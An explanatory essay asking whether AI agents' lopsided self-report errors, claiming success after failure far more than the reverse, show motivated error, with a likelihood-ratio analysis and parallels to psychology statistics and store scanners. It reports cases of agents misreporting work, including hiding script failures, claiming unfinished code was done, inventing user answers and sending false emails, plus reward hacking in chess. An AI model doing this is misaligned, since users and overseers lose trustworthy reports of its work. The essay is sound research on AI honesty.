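# The asymmetry between overclaimed and underclaimed success as evidence of motivated error in AI systems

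## The argument and the terms it uses

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that let it carry out a task over many steps. When an agent stops, it usually writes the user a message about how the work went. Some of these messages are wrong, and people who work with agents have noticed that agents tend to report success after failing much more often than they report failure after succeeding. One argument is that this imbalance is evidence of a motive, because an agent that was merely bad at judging its own work would make mistakes in both directions.

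Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), an essay for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a small case. Greenblatt had an agent set up some new development machines with an existing script. The script printed errors indicating that it had failed, but the agent left them out of its message and reported the task as done. Greenblatt noticed only when he started using the machines, and when he asked, the agent readily acknowledged that the script had failed. The omission may have been a simple slip, but it was convenient because it let the agent report success, and the argument depends on that convenience.

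### Self-reports and ground truth

A self-report is what an agent says about the outcome or extent of its own work. Judging one requires the ground truth, which is the actual outcome, established without relying on the agent's word. For the setup script, the ground truth is the state of the machines or the error messages themselves.

Researchers mostly establish the ground truth in one of two ways. Some inspect the state of the world after the agent stops. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, used AppWorld, a set of tasks involving personal apps, where the contents of a database determine whether the agent did the job. *An agent's account of its own work is not evidence of what* (2026), a much smaller test of web-browsing agents, fixed a success condition before each run, never showed it to the agent, and checked the page afterwards.

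Others read the transcript, the full log of the agent's actions and its tools' outputs. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review collections of files, then searched the transcripts for the files' contents. They used a lenient standard, counting a file as covered if a single line unique to it appeared in a tool's output.

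The two methods can lead to different verdicts on the same run. For example, an agent that skips a third of the files may still find every bug, but its claim to have read them all is false.

An agent overclaims when it reports success on a task that failed, or reports completing work it did not do. It underclaims when it reports failure on a task that succeeded, or reports that work is incomplete when it has done it.

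| | Agent reports success | Agent reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Task succeeded | accurate report | underclaim |
| Task failed | overclaim | accurate report |

The overclaim rate is the share of failed tasks that the agent reports as successes. The underclaim rate is the share of successful tasks that it reports as failures. The denominators differ, so an agent that fails most of its tasks has many chances to overclaim and few to underclaim. Skew is the degree to which reporting errors favour apparent success over apparent failure.

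Omission, which means leaving a known gap or failure out of a report without stating anything false, does not fit in the table. The setup agent went further than omission by calling the task done. If it had written only that it ran the script on each machine, the report would have been true, but Greenblatt would have been no better off. Smyth and colleagues count omissions separately from explicit false claims but class both as misleading. Under the rubric in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a 2026 study of real coding sessions, a gap is excusable only if the agent names it. By that standard, a vague caveat, such as an invitation to get in touch about any issues, does not excuse an agent for leaving out that nobody ran the test suite.

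Overclaims are much easier to illustrate than underclaims, but there are rough examples of both in the AI Village, a long-running project in which agents with their own computers pursue open-ended goals. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes Claude Opus 4.1 claiming to be winning at mahjong when it had not matched a single piece. In the other direction, Gemini 2.5 Pro found an idle game, did very well at it, and then gave up because the screen would not scroll, although there was nothing to scroll to. This is close to reporting failure after a success, though not quite the same, and it shows that an agent can judge its situation to be worse than it is.

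### The argument in steps

Laid out in full, the argument runs:

1. An agent that honestly misjudges its own work will sometimes take failure for success and sometimes take success for failure.
2. The errors in agents' self-reports mostly favour apparent success.
3. So something other than incompetence steers those errors.
4. That something is a motive: the wrong answer makes the agent look good, or earns reward.

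"Reward" here means the score a grader gives an agent's attempts during reinforcement learning, one of the methods developers use to train agents. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader cannot see everything the agent did, a confident claim of completion may score better than an honest admission that the task is unfinished.

Step 2 only requires counting, but the count has to include both overclaims and underclaims. Smyth and colleagues, for instance, have no category for an agent that read every file but reported that it had not. Steps 1 and 4 raise more interesting problems.

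Step 1 assumes that honest error is symmetric, which may not be true. People regularly underestimate how long a job will take, and this is generally regarded as an honest mistake. An agent's judgement could also lean towards success without any motive. In that case the skew would be real, but step 3 would not follow, because honest error could explain the skew.

Step 4 assumes that if balanced incompetence didn't produce the skew, a motive must have. An agent with perfectly balanced judgement might still write reports that skew towards success, because of the texts it learned to write from or the point at which it tends to stop working. The argument therefore needs a reason to choose motive over these other explanations.

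### Three rival explanations

The simplest account of an agent's reporting errors is honest noise, in which the agent is unreliable but not biased toward overclaiming or underclaiming success. On this view, the setup agent overlooked a few lines in a long printout, and on another day it would have mistaken a harmless warning for a fatal one. Such errors should show little skew over many tasks, so a large and persistent skew counts against this account.

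Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, have a measure that partly addresses this. It divides a model's errors into inconsistent ones (variance) and consistent ones (bias), and scores the mix from 0 (all bias) to 1 (all variance). A low score would rule out pure noise but would not show the direction of the errors, since an agent that always underrated its work would be just as consistent as one that always overrated it.

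Honest but optimistic judgement is a harder explanation to rule out. The agent's assessment still leans towards success, but not because of how the answer will look or score. Setup scripts usually work, and many of the warnings they print do not matter. An agent that had learned this would occasionally mistake a real failure for a success. Psychologists have had the same dispute about people. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, recounts how critics in the 1970s reinterpreted the supposed demonstrations of self-serving thinking. They argued that people may have reached flattering conclusions because those conclusions seemed more plausible, given what they already believed.

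The last explanation is motivated error, an error made more likely because the wrong answer makes the agent look good or earns reward. *Motivated Errors* (Exley and Kessler, 2019) uses the phrase for human decisions. It reports that people made certain mistakes only when the mistakes served their own interests, and that the mistakes disappeared or shrank dramatically once the self-serving motive was gone. This suggests a way to distinguish motivated error from optimism. An optimist's errors depend on the evidence and past experience, while a motivated agent's errors should also change when the payoff for a wrong answer changes and the evidence stays the same.

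The distinction between these two is less clear than it looks. An agent may be optimistic because optimistic reports scored well during training. Its assessment may be sincere, in whatever sense that applies to a language model, but its optimism is still motivated error under the definition just given, because it results from that reward. Optimism from another source, such as an accurate sense that most scripts work, is honest.

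It can be hard to tell whether an individual error is motivated. In the browser test, an agent running on the model Llama-3.3-70B had to log in to a website. It entered the username and password, pressed the button, and correctly observed that a Logout link had appeared, which meant the login had worked. Then it clicked the link and logged itself out. Its final report said that a Login link was present, "indicating a successful login". This is an overclaim, but motive explains very little of it, because the agent had succeeded one step earlier and could have reported that truthfully. Confusion seems the better explanation, although a bias towards good news might still explain why the confused agent claimed success instead of remarking that the page had changed.

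### Two senses of "motivated"

The word "motivated" suggests wanting something, so people are reasonably wary of applying it to software. Kunda used "motivation" to mean any wish, desire or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning, and left open how the mind represents motives. For AI systems, it helps to separate a weak sense of the word from a strong one.

An agent's errors are motivated in the weak sense if they follow what training rewards, even if nothing in the system registers that the task failed. Much of the technical literature already uses similarly undemanding terms. *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) studies how models answer multiple-choice questions that contain a hint favouring one option. Models may switch to the hinted option and then write reasoning that justifies it without acknowledging the hint. The paper calls this motivated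 reasoning, a label that does not require the model to want anything.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), defines misalignment broadly enough to include the weak sense as well. It separates misalignment, where an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, from mistakes, where the system did not know its outputs would cause harm. "Knowingly" does not seem to require awareness, because the paper uses a very broad notion of knowing that includes cases where the model has learned an "instinctive" bias. A trained reflex to write "done" would therefore plausibly count as misalignment.

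Some people think this stretches the vocabulary too far. The essay *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* argues that even hallucinations, the false statements models make up when they lack an answer, are misalignment, because training rewards guessing and does not reward admitting ignorance. A reader objected in the comments that this definition is so loose that it would cover any departure from ideal behaviour, including ordinary buggy code. The objection also applies in part to the weak sense of "motivated". But calling errors motivated, even in the weak sense, implies that they will track reward, which calling them bugs does not.

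In the strong sense, the system represents the failure and reports success anyway. The clearest evidence would be an agent that records a failed test in its written reasoning and then tells the user that the tests pass. The rubric in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* counts that combination as a mark of flagrant misbehaviour, but does not rate an honest misreading of a log as severe on the agent's part.

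Real transcripts often fall in between. In one session from that study, an agent was supposed to interview a user about design decisions, but the question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. After each one, the agent's reasoning named a specific choice the user had supposedly made. The agent then saved the invented choices to a file for other agents to rely on. Its reasoning never acknowledges that the answers were missing, so the best evidence for the strong sense is absent. But the study classes the episode as fabrication, not error, because an empty answer gives an agent nothing to misread.

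Tekofsky found something similar in the AI Village. Claude Opus 4.1's memory notes recorded that a charity had rejected its online tool, next to another agent's claim that the charity's reply amounted to "social proof". Opus 4.1 then sent emails saying that the charity had validated the tool and was deploying it globally, although the rejection was still in its notes. Tekofsky found no case, across 16 models, of an agent stating an intention to lie and then lying.

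### What Greenblatt observed

The setup script is one of many examples Greenblatt lists. He worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and he uses the term "apparent-success-seeking" for the general tendency he saw in them to make their work look successful, possibly at the expense of other aims.

Overselling was the most common complaint. On large tasks with loose instructions, Opus 4.5 fairly consistently left parts undone and then claimed to have finished, often with a long list of accomplishments and sometimes with checkmarks. It tended to skip the tricky parts, where nobody could tell at a glance whether the work was complete. In one case, Greenblatt asked it to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program handle other work while it waits, and to make the program interruptible at various points. Opus 4.5 wrote asynchronous versions of most of the functions,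 but it never tested them, added none of the interruptions and left the program using the old code. The existing tests passed only because they tested that old code. In its summary, Opus 4.5 called this an "additive approach" that preserved backward compatibility.

When an AI reviewer pointed out missing work, the agent would also downplay it by calling it a documented limitation, leaving it for later, or citing time constraints that did not exist. Greenblatt tried allowing the agent to stop only after it produced a fixed statement that it had completed the task and gone through a checklist, but the agent sometimes produced the statement when it was false.

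The most telling observation for the argument from asymmetry is that Greenblatt "virtually never" saw a model say that it had finished something but might have done it badly. An agent that so rarely expresses doubt about its work will rarely underclaim. When the models admitted failure, they tended to blame obstacles outside their control or to call a result impossible when it was only difficult. An agent that does this admits that it failed, so its report is not an overclaim, but the report still errs in the agent's favour. Counting only successes and failures would miss this kind of error.

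These are one user's impressions, supplemented by what other people told him, and his usage is unusual. He gives agents very hard tasks whose results are difficult to check, and often leaves them running unsupervised for long stretches. He expects people who work interactively on ordinary programming to see much less of this. He reports no clear, obviously intentional lie from an Anthropic model, and for many of his examples he could not tell how much of the problem was alignment (the model not trying to do what he asked) and how much was capability (the model not being able to). Models have also changed since April 2026, although Smyth and colleagues found in September 2026 that misleading reports were common in newer models from several companies.

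Greenblatt's essay describes what went wrong in his projects. He does not argue from the direction of the errors, and the essay was not designed to support that inference. A user is bound to notice a machine that does not work, but few people would write down the pleasant surprise of finding that a machine works after an agent has apologised for failing to set it up.

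## How strongly lopsided errors count as evidence

Suppose someone recorded both underclaims and overclaims, and most of the errors were still overclaims. How strongly that imbalance supports a motive depends on how well a motive would have predicted it compared with other explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* states that evidence supports one hypothesis over another if it was more probable under the first than under the second. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strong the support is.

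### Eighteen overclaims in twenty errors

Suppose an agent makes 20 reporting errors, 18 overclaims and 2 underclaims. To compare explanations, we need the probability under each one that a given error is an overclaim. For honest noise, which favors neither direction, the probability is 0.5. For illustration, we use 0.9 for motivated error and 0.85 for honest optimism, since nobody knows the true values.

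If the errors are independent and each has a chance p of being an overclaim, the probability of exactly 18 overclaims is 190 × p¹⁸ × (1 − p)², where 190 is the number of possible orders of 18 overclaims and 2 other errors.

| Explanation | Chance that an error is an overclaim | Probability of exactly 18 in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest noise | 0.5 | 0.000181 |
| Honest optimism | 0.85 | 0.229 |
| Motivated error | 0.9 | 0.285 |

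The tally favours motive over noise by about 1,574 to 1, but it favours motive over optimism by only about 1.24 to 1, which is very weak evidence.

The difference comes from how much each error changes the odds. When motive is compared with noise, each overclaim multiplies the odds of motive by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, so 18 overclaims multiply them by about 39,000. The two underclaims each divide the odds by five, which leaves a factor of 1,574. When motive is compared with optimism, each overclaim multiplies the odds by only 1.06, so all 18 multiply them by 2.8, and the two underclaims reduce that factor by more than half.

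If nine errors in ten continued to be overclaims, about eight errors would favour motive over noise by 20 to 1, but it would take about 275 to favour motive over optimism by as much. The second figure assumes that optimism implies 0.85. If optimism implied 0.9, the same as motive, no number of errors would distinguish the two.

In practice, neither explanation gives an exact proportion of errors that should be overclaims. "A motive makes most errors overclaims" covers every value from just above 0.5 up to 1. The encyclopedia calls this a composite hypothesis, and its likelihood depends on how much weight each value in the range gets. With equal weight on everything from 0.5 to 1, the tally favors motive over noise by about 526 to 1 instead of 1,574 to 1, because some of the weight falls on values that fit the tally badly. A version of optimism with the same range and weights would have the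 same likelihood as motive, so the tally could not distinguish between them.

So the number is large mostly because symmetric noise is a weak hypothesis to compare against. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) makes a related criticism of research on "scheming", in which AI systems supposedly pursue hidden aims of their own. It argues that many studies in effect use perfect behaviour as their baseline, which is inadequate because randomness alone makes behaviour imperfect. One study of models that cheat at chess counted unexpected moves as hacking because the agent might be trying to confuse its opponent, but weak players also make unexpected moves. *Lessons from a Chimp* is less critical of the same study's finding that OpenAI's model o3 tried to rewrite the state of the board in 74% of games, which is hard to explain as weak play. Similarly, evidence of a motive in self-reports has to be something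 that an honest optimist would rarely produce.

### Where prior odds come in

The odds after seeing the evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so the conclusion depends on both. Someone who initially thought noise 100 times as plausible as motive would, after seeing the 20 errors, favour motive by about 16 to 1. Someone who initially thought optimism ten times as plausible as motive would still think it about eight times as plausible.

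If all three explanations start out equally likely, the tally leaves motive with a probability of about 55%, optimism with about 45% and noise with less than 0.05%. The argument from asymmetry is therefore most convincing to people who have never considered optimism. For anyone who has, the tally barely changes the relative odds of optimism and motive, so they will need other evidence to choose between them, such as how the developer trained the agent or how often the tasks succeed.

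Some statisticians, known as likelihoodists, think researchers should report only the likelihood ratio and let readers supply their own prior odds. That is reasonable here if the report gives both ratios, because publishing 1,574 to 1 without 1.24 to 1 would mislead nearly everyone.

### Twenty runs of one task

The calculation also assumed that the errors were independent, which is easy to get wrong. The simplest way to collect 20 errors is to run an agent repeatedly on one task it tends to misreport. Suppose the task involves a script that prints "finished" whether or not it worked. The agent may report success in every run because of that message, and all 20 errors would then have the same cause. If the runs always agreed, the 20 errors would carry no more information than a single overclaim, and the ratio of motive to noise would be 1.8 to 1.

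*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains that a model's repeated answers to one prompt are related because they share the prompt's difficulty, its topic and whatever influence it has on the model. In one of its analyses, treating each answer as independent would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found a milder version of the problem in a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages made the margin of error about three times as wide, so the test provided roughly a ninth of the information its question count suggested.

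A standard correction from survey sampling divides the number of observations by the "design effect" to get the equivalent number of independent observations. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the design effect as 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of observations in each group and ρ is how strongly observations in the same group resemble one another.

In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran agents 64 times on each question in GAIA, a set of questions that call for reasoning and tools. They estimated ρ, the share of the variation in correctness that came from differences between questions rather than between runs of the same question. It ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.77 for GPT-5 on easier ones. Twenty runs of one task are worth about three independent observations when ρ is 0.30,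 and barely more than one when it is 0.77.

Shrinking the evidence in proportion turns 1,574 to 1 into about 3 to 1 in the first case and 1.6 to 1 in the second. This adjustment is rough and uses figures for right and wrong answers, which may cluster more or less than reporting errors do. Still, it suggests that seemingly overwhelming evidence against noise can nearly disappear if all the errors come from one task.

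The remedy is to spread the runs over more tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that, when tasks differ a lot in difficulty, 400 runs over 100 tasks can give a margin of error 68% smaller than 400 runs over 10. In the overclaiming study, Smyth and colleagues ran almost every model 20 times on each of five file-review jobs. That gives a good picture of how a model behaves on those jobs, but the rates varied strongly from job to job, and Smyth and colleagues caution that repeated runs do not substitute for a more diverse set of tasks.

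### Bias, variance and the "hot mess" study

More tasks will average out random error but will not remove a constant lean. Statisticians separate the two with an identity:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between an agent's average answer and the truth. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around their average. Suppose a job is 60% complete. An agent that always reports 80% has a squared error of 20², or 400, and all of it is bias. Another agent reports 40% half the time and 80% the other half. Its average squared error is also 400, but its reports average 60%, so all of its error is variance.

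*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses this split to examine whether AI systems, as they become more capable, are likely to fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by being a "hot mess" that pursues nothing in particular. Its main measure, error-incoherence, is the 0-to-1 score from the previous section, the share of a model's total error that comes from variance.

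The researchers asked a fixed model the same question at least 30 times and looked at how its answers varied. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family, all from 2025 and well behind current systems. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, a questionnaire about safety-related attitudes, and SWE-bench, where an agent repairs real software and unit tests check the repair. The researchers also trained small models to imitate each step of a procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function.

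Their firmest finding is that, in every setting, the longer models spent reasoning or acting, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions tend to take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts were considerably less consistent in their errors than the shorter half, although about equally accurate. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that this may be because a short chain of reasoning can justify only one or two of the answer options, while a long chain can justify more. In that case, the pattern would come from the questions and would reveal little about the models.

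The results on model size are mixed. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, they erred no more consistently, and possibly less so, though the trend was noisy. In the imitation task, larger models reduced bias faster than variance, as if they learned the right objective before they learned to achieve it reliably. Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent in a summary they revised after online criticism. One critique, *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, accused them of emphasising results selectively. One of the researchers conceded in the comments that parts of the original summary were sloppy, but defended the paper.

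The main finding, that long work produces erratic errors, does not establish that overclaims by long-running agents are probably noise. Hägele and colleagues scored answers, code and stated attitudes, and did not look at what agents said about their own work. They also chose tasks where, in their judgement, the training objective did not differ meaningfully from what the developers intended. The worry about overclaims is that training rewards looking successful, which developers did not intend. Hägele and colleagues count this kind of gap as a separate part of bias and expect it to dominate where objectives are badly specified. They conclude that reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its developers did not intend, deserves relatively more attention.

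### Why neither pattern settles the question of motive

A model can make systematic errors without a motive. Critics of the "hot mess" paper pointed out that a broken model that gives the same answer to everything has perfectly consistent errors, and one of the researchers agreed. In the imitation task, the smallest models' failures became more consistent because the models lacked the ability to stay on the right path and eventually got stuck.

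The same could happen with self-reports. An agent that ends every message with "task complete" because the phrase is in a template it copies will overclaim every time it fails and never underclaim. These errors are honest unless the agent learned to use the template through reward. Later sections discuss where honest optimism comes from and experiments that could distinguish it from motivated error.

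Motivated behaviour can also be inconsistent. One commenter on the critique argued that a capable system with the wrong goal would usually do whatever served that goal best, so its failures should look alike. Another replied that the best strategy is often to act at random. Good poker players, for example, bluff with only some of their weak hands, because opponents would soon catch on if they bluffed with all of them. Under the "hot mess" measure, that variation would count as incoherence. The first commenter seems right about cases where the best action is always the same. But an agent that overclaimed only when it expected nobody to check would give different reports in different runs, depending on what it noticed in each.

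The measure can miss a strong skew even without any strategy of this kind. Suppose an agent overclaims on one in ten of its failed tasks, at random, and never underclaims. If a report of success counts as 1 and a report of failure as 0, the correct report on a failed task is 0 and the agent's average report is 0.1. Its squared bias is then 0.01 and its variance is 0.09, so variance makes up 90% of its error. By that measure the agent looks like a hot mess, even though every error it makes is in its favour. Repeating a failed task cannot reveal the skew, because an overclaim is the only reporting error the agent can make there. The skew shows up only when failed tasks are compared with tasks the agent completed.

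## How the direction of errors has been used to judge people

Investigators compared favourable and unfavourable errors long before AI agents existed. They checked whether scientists' mistakes tended to support their own theories, and whether shops' mistakes tended to overcharge customers. Most of these investigators had only the direction of the errors as evidence, but two economists also changed people's motives to see whether the errors would change.

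### Recording errors in behavioural research

Rosnow and Rosenthal (1997), in *People studying people*, compare bias to a grocer's thumb on the scale, which makes every reading too high no matter how many times the grocer weighs the same grapes.

Robert Rosenthal, a psychologist who studied how experimenters bias their own results, looked for this kind of bias in scientists' records in a 1978 review called *How often are our numbers wrong?* Researchers sometimes make mistakes when they record the behaviour they observe. If these mistakes are random, they should help the researcher's hypothesis about as often as they hurt it. Rosenthal counted the recording errors he could detect in a small set of experiments and found that they favoured the hypothesis more often than chance would predict.

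Rosnow and Rosenthal make no claims beyond this set of experiments, which happened to be at hand and were not a random sample. The result also covers only detected errors, and detecting a recording error requires something to compare the record with, such as a second observer's notes. Experiments with a second record may not be typical.

They also do not conclude that the researchers were cheating. In their view, scientists rarely try to distort the truth, and most systematic error is unintentional. They retell the story of a radiologist who saw a button on an X-ray and assumed it was on the patient's vest, where a button would normally be, when it was stuck in the patient's throat. The radiologist had nothing to gain from this mistake, so expectation alone was enough to cause it.

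This makes Rosenthal's count hard to interpret. Researchers usually expect the result they hope for, so their errors would lean in the same direction whether expectation or desire caused them. To separate the two, we would need cases where they differ, such as a researcher who expects to find an effect but would prefer not to.

### Misreported statistics in psychology

Published statistics in psychology allow a much larger count of errors. Psychologists usually report a p-value, which is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as theirs if there were no real effect. By convention, a result with a p-value below 0.05 is "significant", and significant results are generally easier to publish. Papers often also give the numbers used to calculate the p-value, so anyone can check it.

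Bakker and Wicherts (2011), in *The (mis)reporting of statistical results in psychology journals*, checked the statistical results in 281 articles. About 18% of the results were wrong. Around 15% of the articles had at least one error that made a nonsignificant result look significant or the reverse. The errors were often in line with what the researchers expected. To find out how the errors had arisen, Bakker and Wicherts asked the articles' authors for their raw data, but only 24% shared it, according to a passage quoted in the blog post *More bad news* (2011).

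Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, automated the check. Their program, statcheck, searches an article for results in the standard format, recalculates each p-value and compares it with the published one. They ran it on 30,717 articles from eight journals, and it found 258,105 results in about half of the articles. Of those results, 9.7% had a p-value that did not match the other numbers. In 1.4%, the mismatch was large enough to change whether the result was significant, which they call a gross inconsistency.

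These gross errors appeared in 1.56% of the results that the papers presented as significant, compared with 0.97% of those presented as nonsignificant. The rate was higher for significant results in seven of the eight journals and equal in the other.

For every result the papers presented as nonsignificant, they presented nearly four as significant. Error rates of 1.56% for the significant results and 0.97% for the nonsignificant ones therefore amount to about 3,080 errors in favour of significance and 510 against. The imbalance is even larger between the overclaim rate, which divides the first count by the number of truly nonsignificant results, and the underclaim rate, which divides the second by the number of truly significant results.

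| Way of counting | Errors towards significance | Errors away from significance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of results presented that way that were wrong | 1.56% | 0.97% | 1.6 to 1 |
| Number of errors | about 3,080 | about 510 | 6 to 1 |
| Share of results that should have gone the other way | about 5.6% | about 0.26% | 21 to 1 |

The right ratio depends on which number in the paper is wrong. If the reported p-value is wrong, the recalculated one is correct and the bottom row is the fair comparison. But the mistake may be in another number, as in Nuijten and colleagues' example of an author who types a test statistic of 1.203 instead of 12.03. The p-value is correct and the result is significant, but statcheck flags it as a false claim of significance. Papers present about 79% of their results as significant, so if such typos were equally likely to reverse either kind of result,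 they would produce nearly four apparent overclaims for every apparent underclaim without any bias. The observed ratio of 6 to 1 is only about 1.6 times that baseline, the figure in the top row.

Statcheck can also flag correct results as errors. It cannot recognise p-values that authors have deliberately raised to allow for running many tests, so it can count a cautious result as an error away from significance. It can also count a legitimate one-sided test, which halves the p-value, as an error toward significance if the authors don't state that the test was one-sided. Neither problem seems large. On 49 articles that researchers had already checked by hand, statcheck extracted only about two-thirds of the results, but it largely matched their classification of which errors were gross.

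A more serious limitation is that Nuijten and colleagues did not know what the researchers whose papers they checked wanted to find. Researchers sometimes want a nonsignificant result, for example to show that two groups did not differ at the start of an experiment. Treating significance as the favourable direction is reasonable on average, but some of the 3,080 errors may have been unwelcome to the researchers who made them.

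### Why favourable errors might survive

Nuijten and colleagues offer three explanations for the lean towards significance. The only one that involves dishonesty is that some researchers may round p-values down on purpose. In an earlier survey the paper cites, about 20% of psychologists admitted to doing this. *The Search for Significance*, a study of p-values in top experimental psychology journals, also interprets its findings as a sign that researchers use their leeway to their own advantage, knowingly or not. For instance, they seem to choose between one-sided and two-sided tests according to which suits them.

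Alternatively, researchers may make errors equally in both directions but correct them unevenly. They check their calculations when a result unexpectedly fails to reach significance, but a pleasing result doesn't prompt them to check. Suppose they make 100 favourable errors and 100 unfavourable ones. Because they recheck most of the disappointing results, they catch 80 of the unfavourable errors, but they catch only 20 of the favourable ones. The published papers will then contain 80 favourable errors and 20 unfavourable ones.

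It is not obvious whether selective rechecking is honest. Rechecking a surprising result is sensible, because surprising results are more likely to be wrong, and a researcher who rechecks only for that reason is not acting from a motive to reach a particular result. But if researchers recheck results because they are disappointed, the errors that remain are motivated. Nobody made those errors on purpose, but they went uncorrected because the researchers liked the results. AI agents could check their work selectively too.

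The third explanation is publication bias. Researchers may be equally likely to err in either direction, but journals prefer papers with significant results, so errors that make a result significant are more likely to appear in print. This probably explains errors in a paper's main finding better than errors in its other statistics, because journals accept or reject whole papers, and the median paper with any results that statcheck could read had 11 such results.

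Other findings do not settle which of these explanations is right. Most of the mismatches did not affect significance. As Nuijten and colleagues point out, nobody gains much by reporting a p-value of 0.38 as 0.37, so most errors are probably accidental. This suggests that psychologists are often careless, but it does not explain why the errors that did affect significance leaned one way. It would help to know whether the harmless errors also lean towards smaller p-values. If they did, a general habit of rounding down would be a better explanation than a wish to cross the 0.05 line.

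If people who bend the rules were responsible for the errors, errors should be more common in papers that show other signs of rule-bending. Bakker (2014), in *Good science, bad science*, a doctoral thesis, reports that errors are related to other questionable practices, such as refusing to share data. But researchers may refuse only because their data are a mess, which would also cause errors. Bakker and Wicherts (2014), in *Outlier Removal and the Relation with Reporting Errors*, studied the practice of dropping extreme data points, which researchers can use to make a result statistically significant. They specified their hypotheses in advance and compared 92 articles that reported dropping data points with 61 that reported dropping none. They found no significant difference in the prevalence of reporting errors.

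The rechecking explanation suggests that having a second person look over the analysis should reduce errors, because a colleague may be less attached to the result. In *Statistical Reporting Errors and Collaboration on Statistical Analyses in Psychological Science* (2014), Veldkamp, Nuijten and colleagues examined whether articles had fewer errors when co-authors shared the statistical work. They found no direct evidence of this, and about one article in five still had a gross error. However, none of the kinds of collaboration they asked about explicitly included checking each other's p-values, so the explanation remains largely untested.

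The lean toward significance appeared in both Bakker and Wicherts's smaller sample and Nuijten and colleagues' much larger one. Its effect on the literature as a whole is modest, since recalculating the p-values lowered the share of significant results from 76.6% to 74.4%. Nobody has established how much of the lean comes from wanting a significant result.

### Overcharges and undercharges at the checkout

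The possible motive is simpler with shop scanners, because a shop makes money when it overcharges. In 1996 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, announced a study of whether scanners charged the correct price and, when they didn't, whether shoppers were more likely to pay too much or too little. It carried out *Price Check* (1996) with the National Institute of Standards and Technology and six states. A larger study, *Price Check II*, followed in 1998.

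In both studies, inspectors picked items at random, compared the price the scanner charged with the lowest price the shop had posted or advertised, and recorded errors in both directions. This was a much better design than counting whatever errors came to light, since complaints would have been almost entirely about overcharges.

In 1998, inspectors checked more than 100,000 items, and the FTC reported that about one in 30 scanned at the wrong price. Sale items had about as many errors as other items, but two-thirds of the errors on sale items were overcharges.

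Shops can overcharge more often than they undercharge on sale items without meaning to. To put an item on sale, a shop has to change its price both on the shelf and in the computer. If someone forgets the computer, the scanner charges the old, higher price, so forgetfulness produces overcharges at the start of a sale. The inspectors' standard also adds to the overcharges. If an item is advertised at $4 but marked $5 on the shelf, charging $5 counts as an overcharge, even though it matches the shelf. This is a fair rule for protecting shoppers, but it gives a careless shop more ways to overcharge than to undercharge. The FTC itself, in a 1998 leaflet, attributed scanning errors to human error, pricing difficulties and management problems.

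A shop that never enters a wrong price on purpose might still be slow to fix its pricing system because the mistakes bring in money. The price errors would be the same whether or not money was the reason for the delay, so counting them would not reveal the motive.

Another 1998 study, *Pricing accuracy at grocery stores and other retail stores using scanners*, found the opposite skew, with undercharges more common than overcharges. It covered 146,518 items in more than 2,000 stores across nine states, and about 96% scanned correctly. Some earlier reports had accused retailers of using scanners to overcharge on purpose. If a skew towards overcharging suggests greed, this result should suggest that the errors were honest.

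Coupons in the News' *Study supermarket scanner errors could be costing you big bucks* (2014) describes researchers' suggestion that undercharges "may simply be a creative fiction". The researchers argue that many only show that staff were slow to take down expired shelf tags. For example, if a price has come down but the old tag is still up, an inspector will record an undercharge even though the customer is paying the current price.

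Shoppers also affect which errors last long enough for an inspector to find them. The FTC advised shoppers to watch the scanner and point out mistakes immediately, but they have a good reason to do so only when they are overcharged. In its brochure for retailers, *Good Pricing Practices?*, the FTC recommends checking every part of the store several times a year and warns that this is the only way to find all the undercharges. So complaints may remove many overcharges while undercharges stay in the computer. This is selective rechecking again, except that the checker is the person who loses from the error. A shop whose errors were originally balanced could end up with mostly undercharges.

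The nine-state result is therefore fairly weak evidence against the idea that retailers in general were rigging their scanners. It is also little help in judging any particular retailer, since a few dishonest chains could go unnoticed in an average over 2,000 stores. *Price Check II* is more useful for finding culprits because it breaks its results down by chain. It also reports the dollar amounts of overcharges and undercharges separately, whereas a simple count would make a shop look generous if it often undercharged by a few cents and occasionally overcharged by several dollars.

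### Changing the motive

Rosenthal, the psychologists and the price inspectors could only study the errors that happened to occur. To infer a motive from the direction of those errors, they needed to know what honest errors would have looked like, and they had to guess. In *Motivated Errors*, the economists Exley and Kessler were able to measure this. They gave people tasks in which a mistake could justify a selfish choice, and compared their errors with those people made when they had no selfish reason to be wrong.

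Suppose participants choose between keeping some money and giving a larger amount to charity, with the donation written as a sum they have to add up. Someone who underestimates the total can keep the money and feel fine about it. If 30% underestimate the total here, but only 5% do when they have nothing to gain either way, then poor arithmetic accounts for about 5 percentage points and the selfish motive for the other 25.

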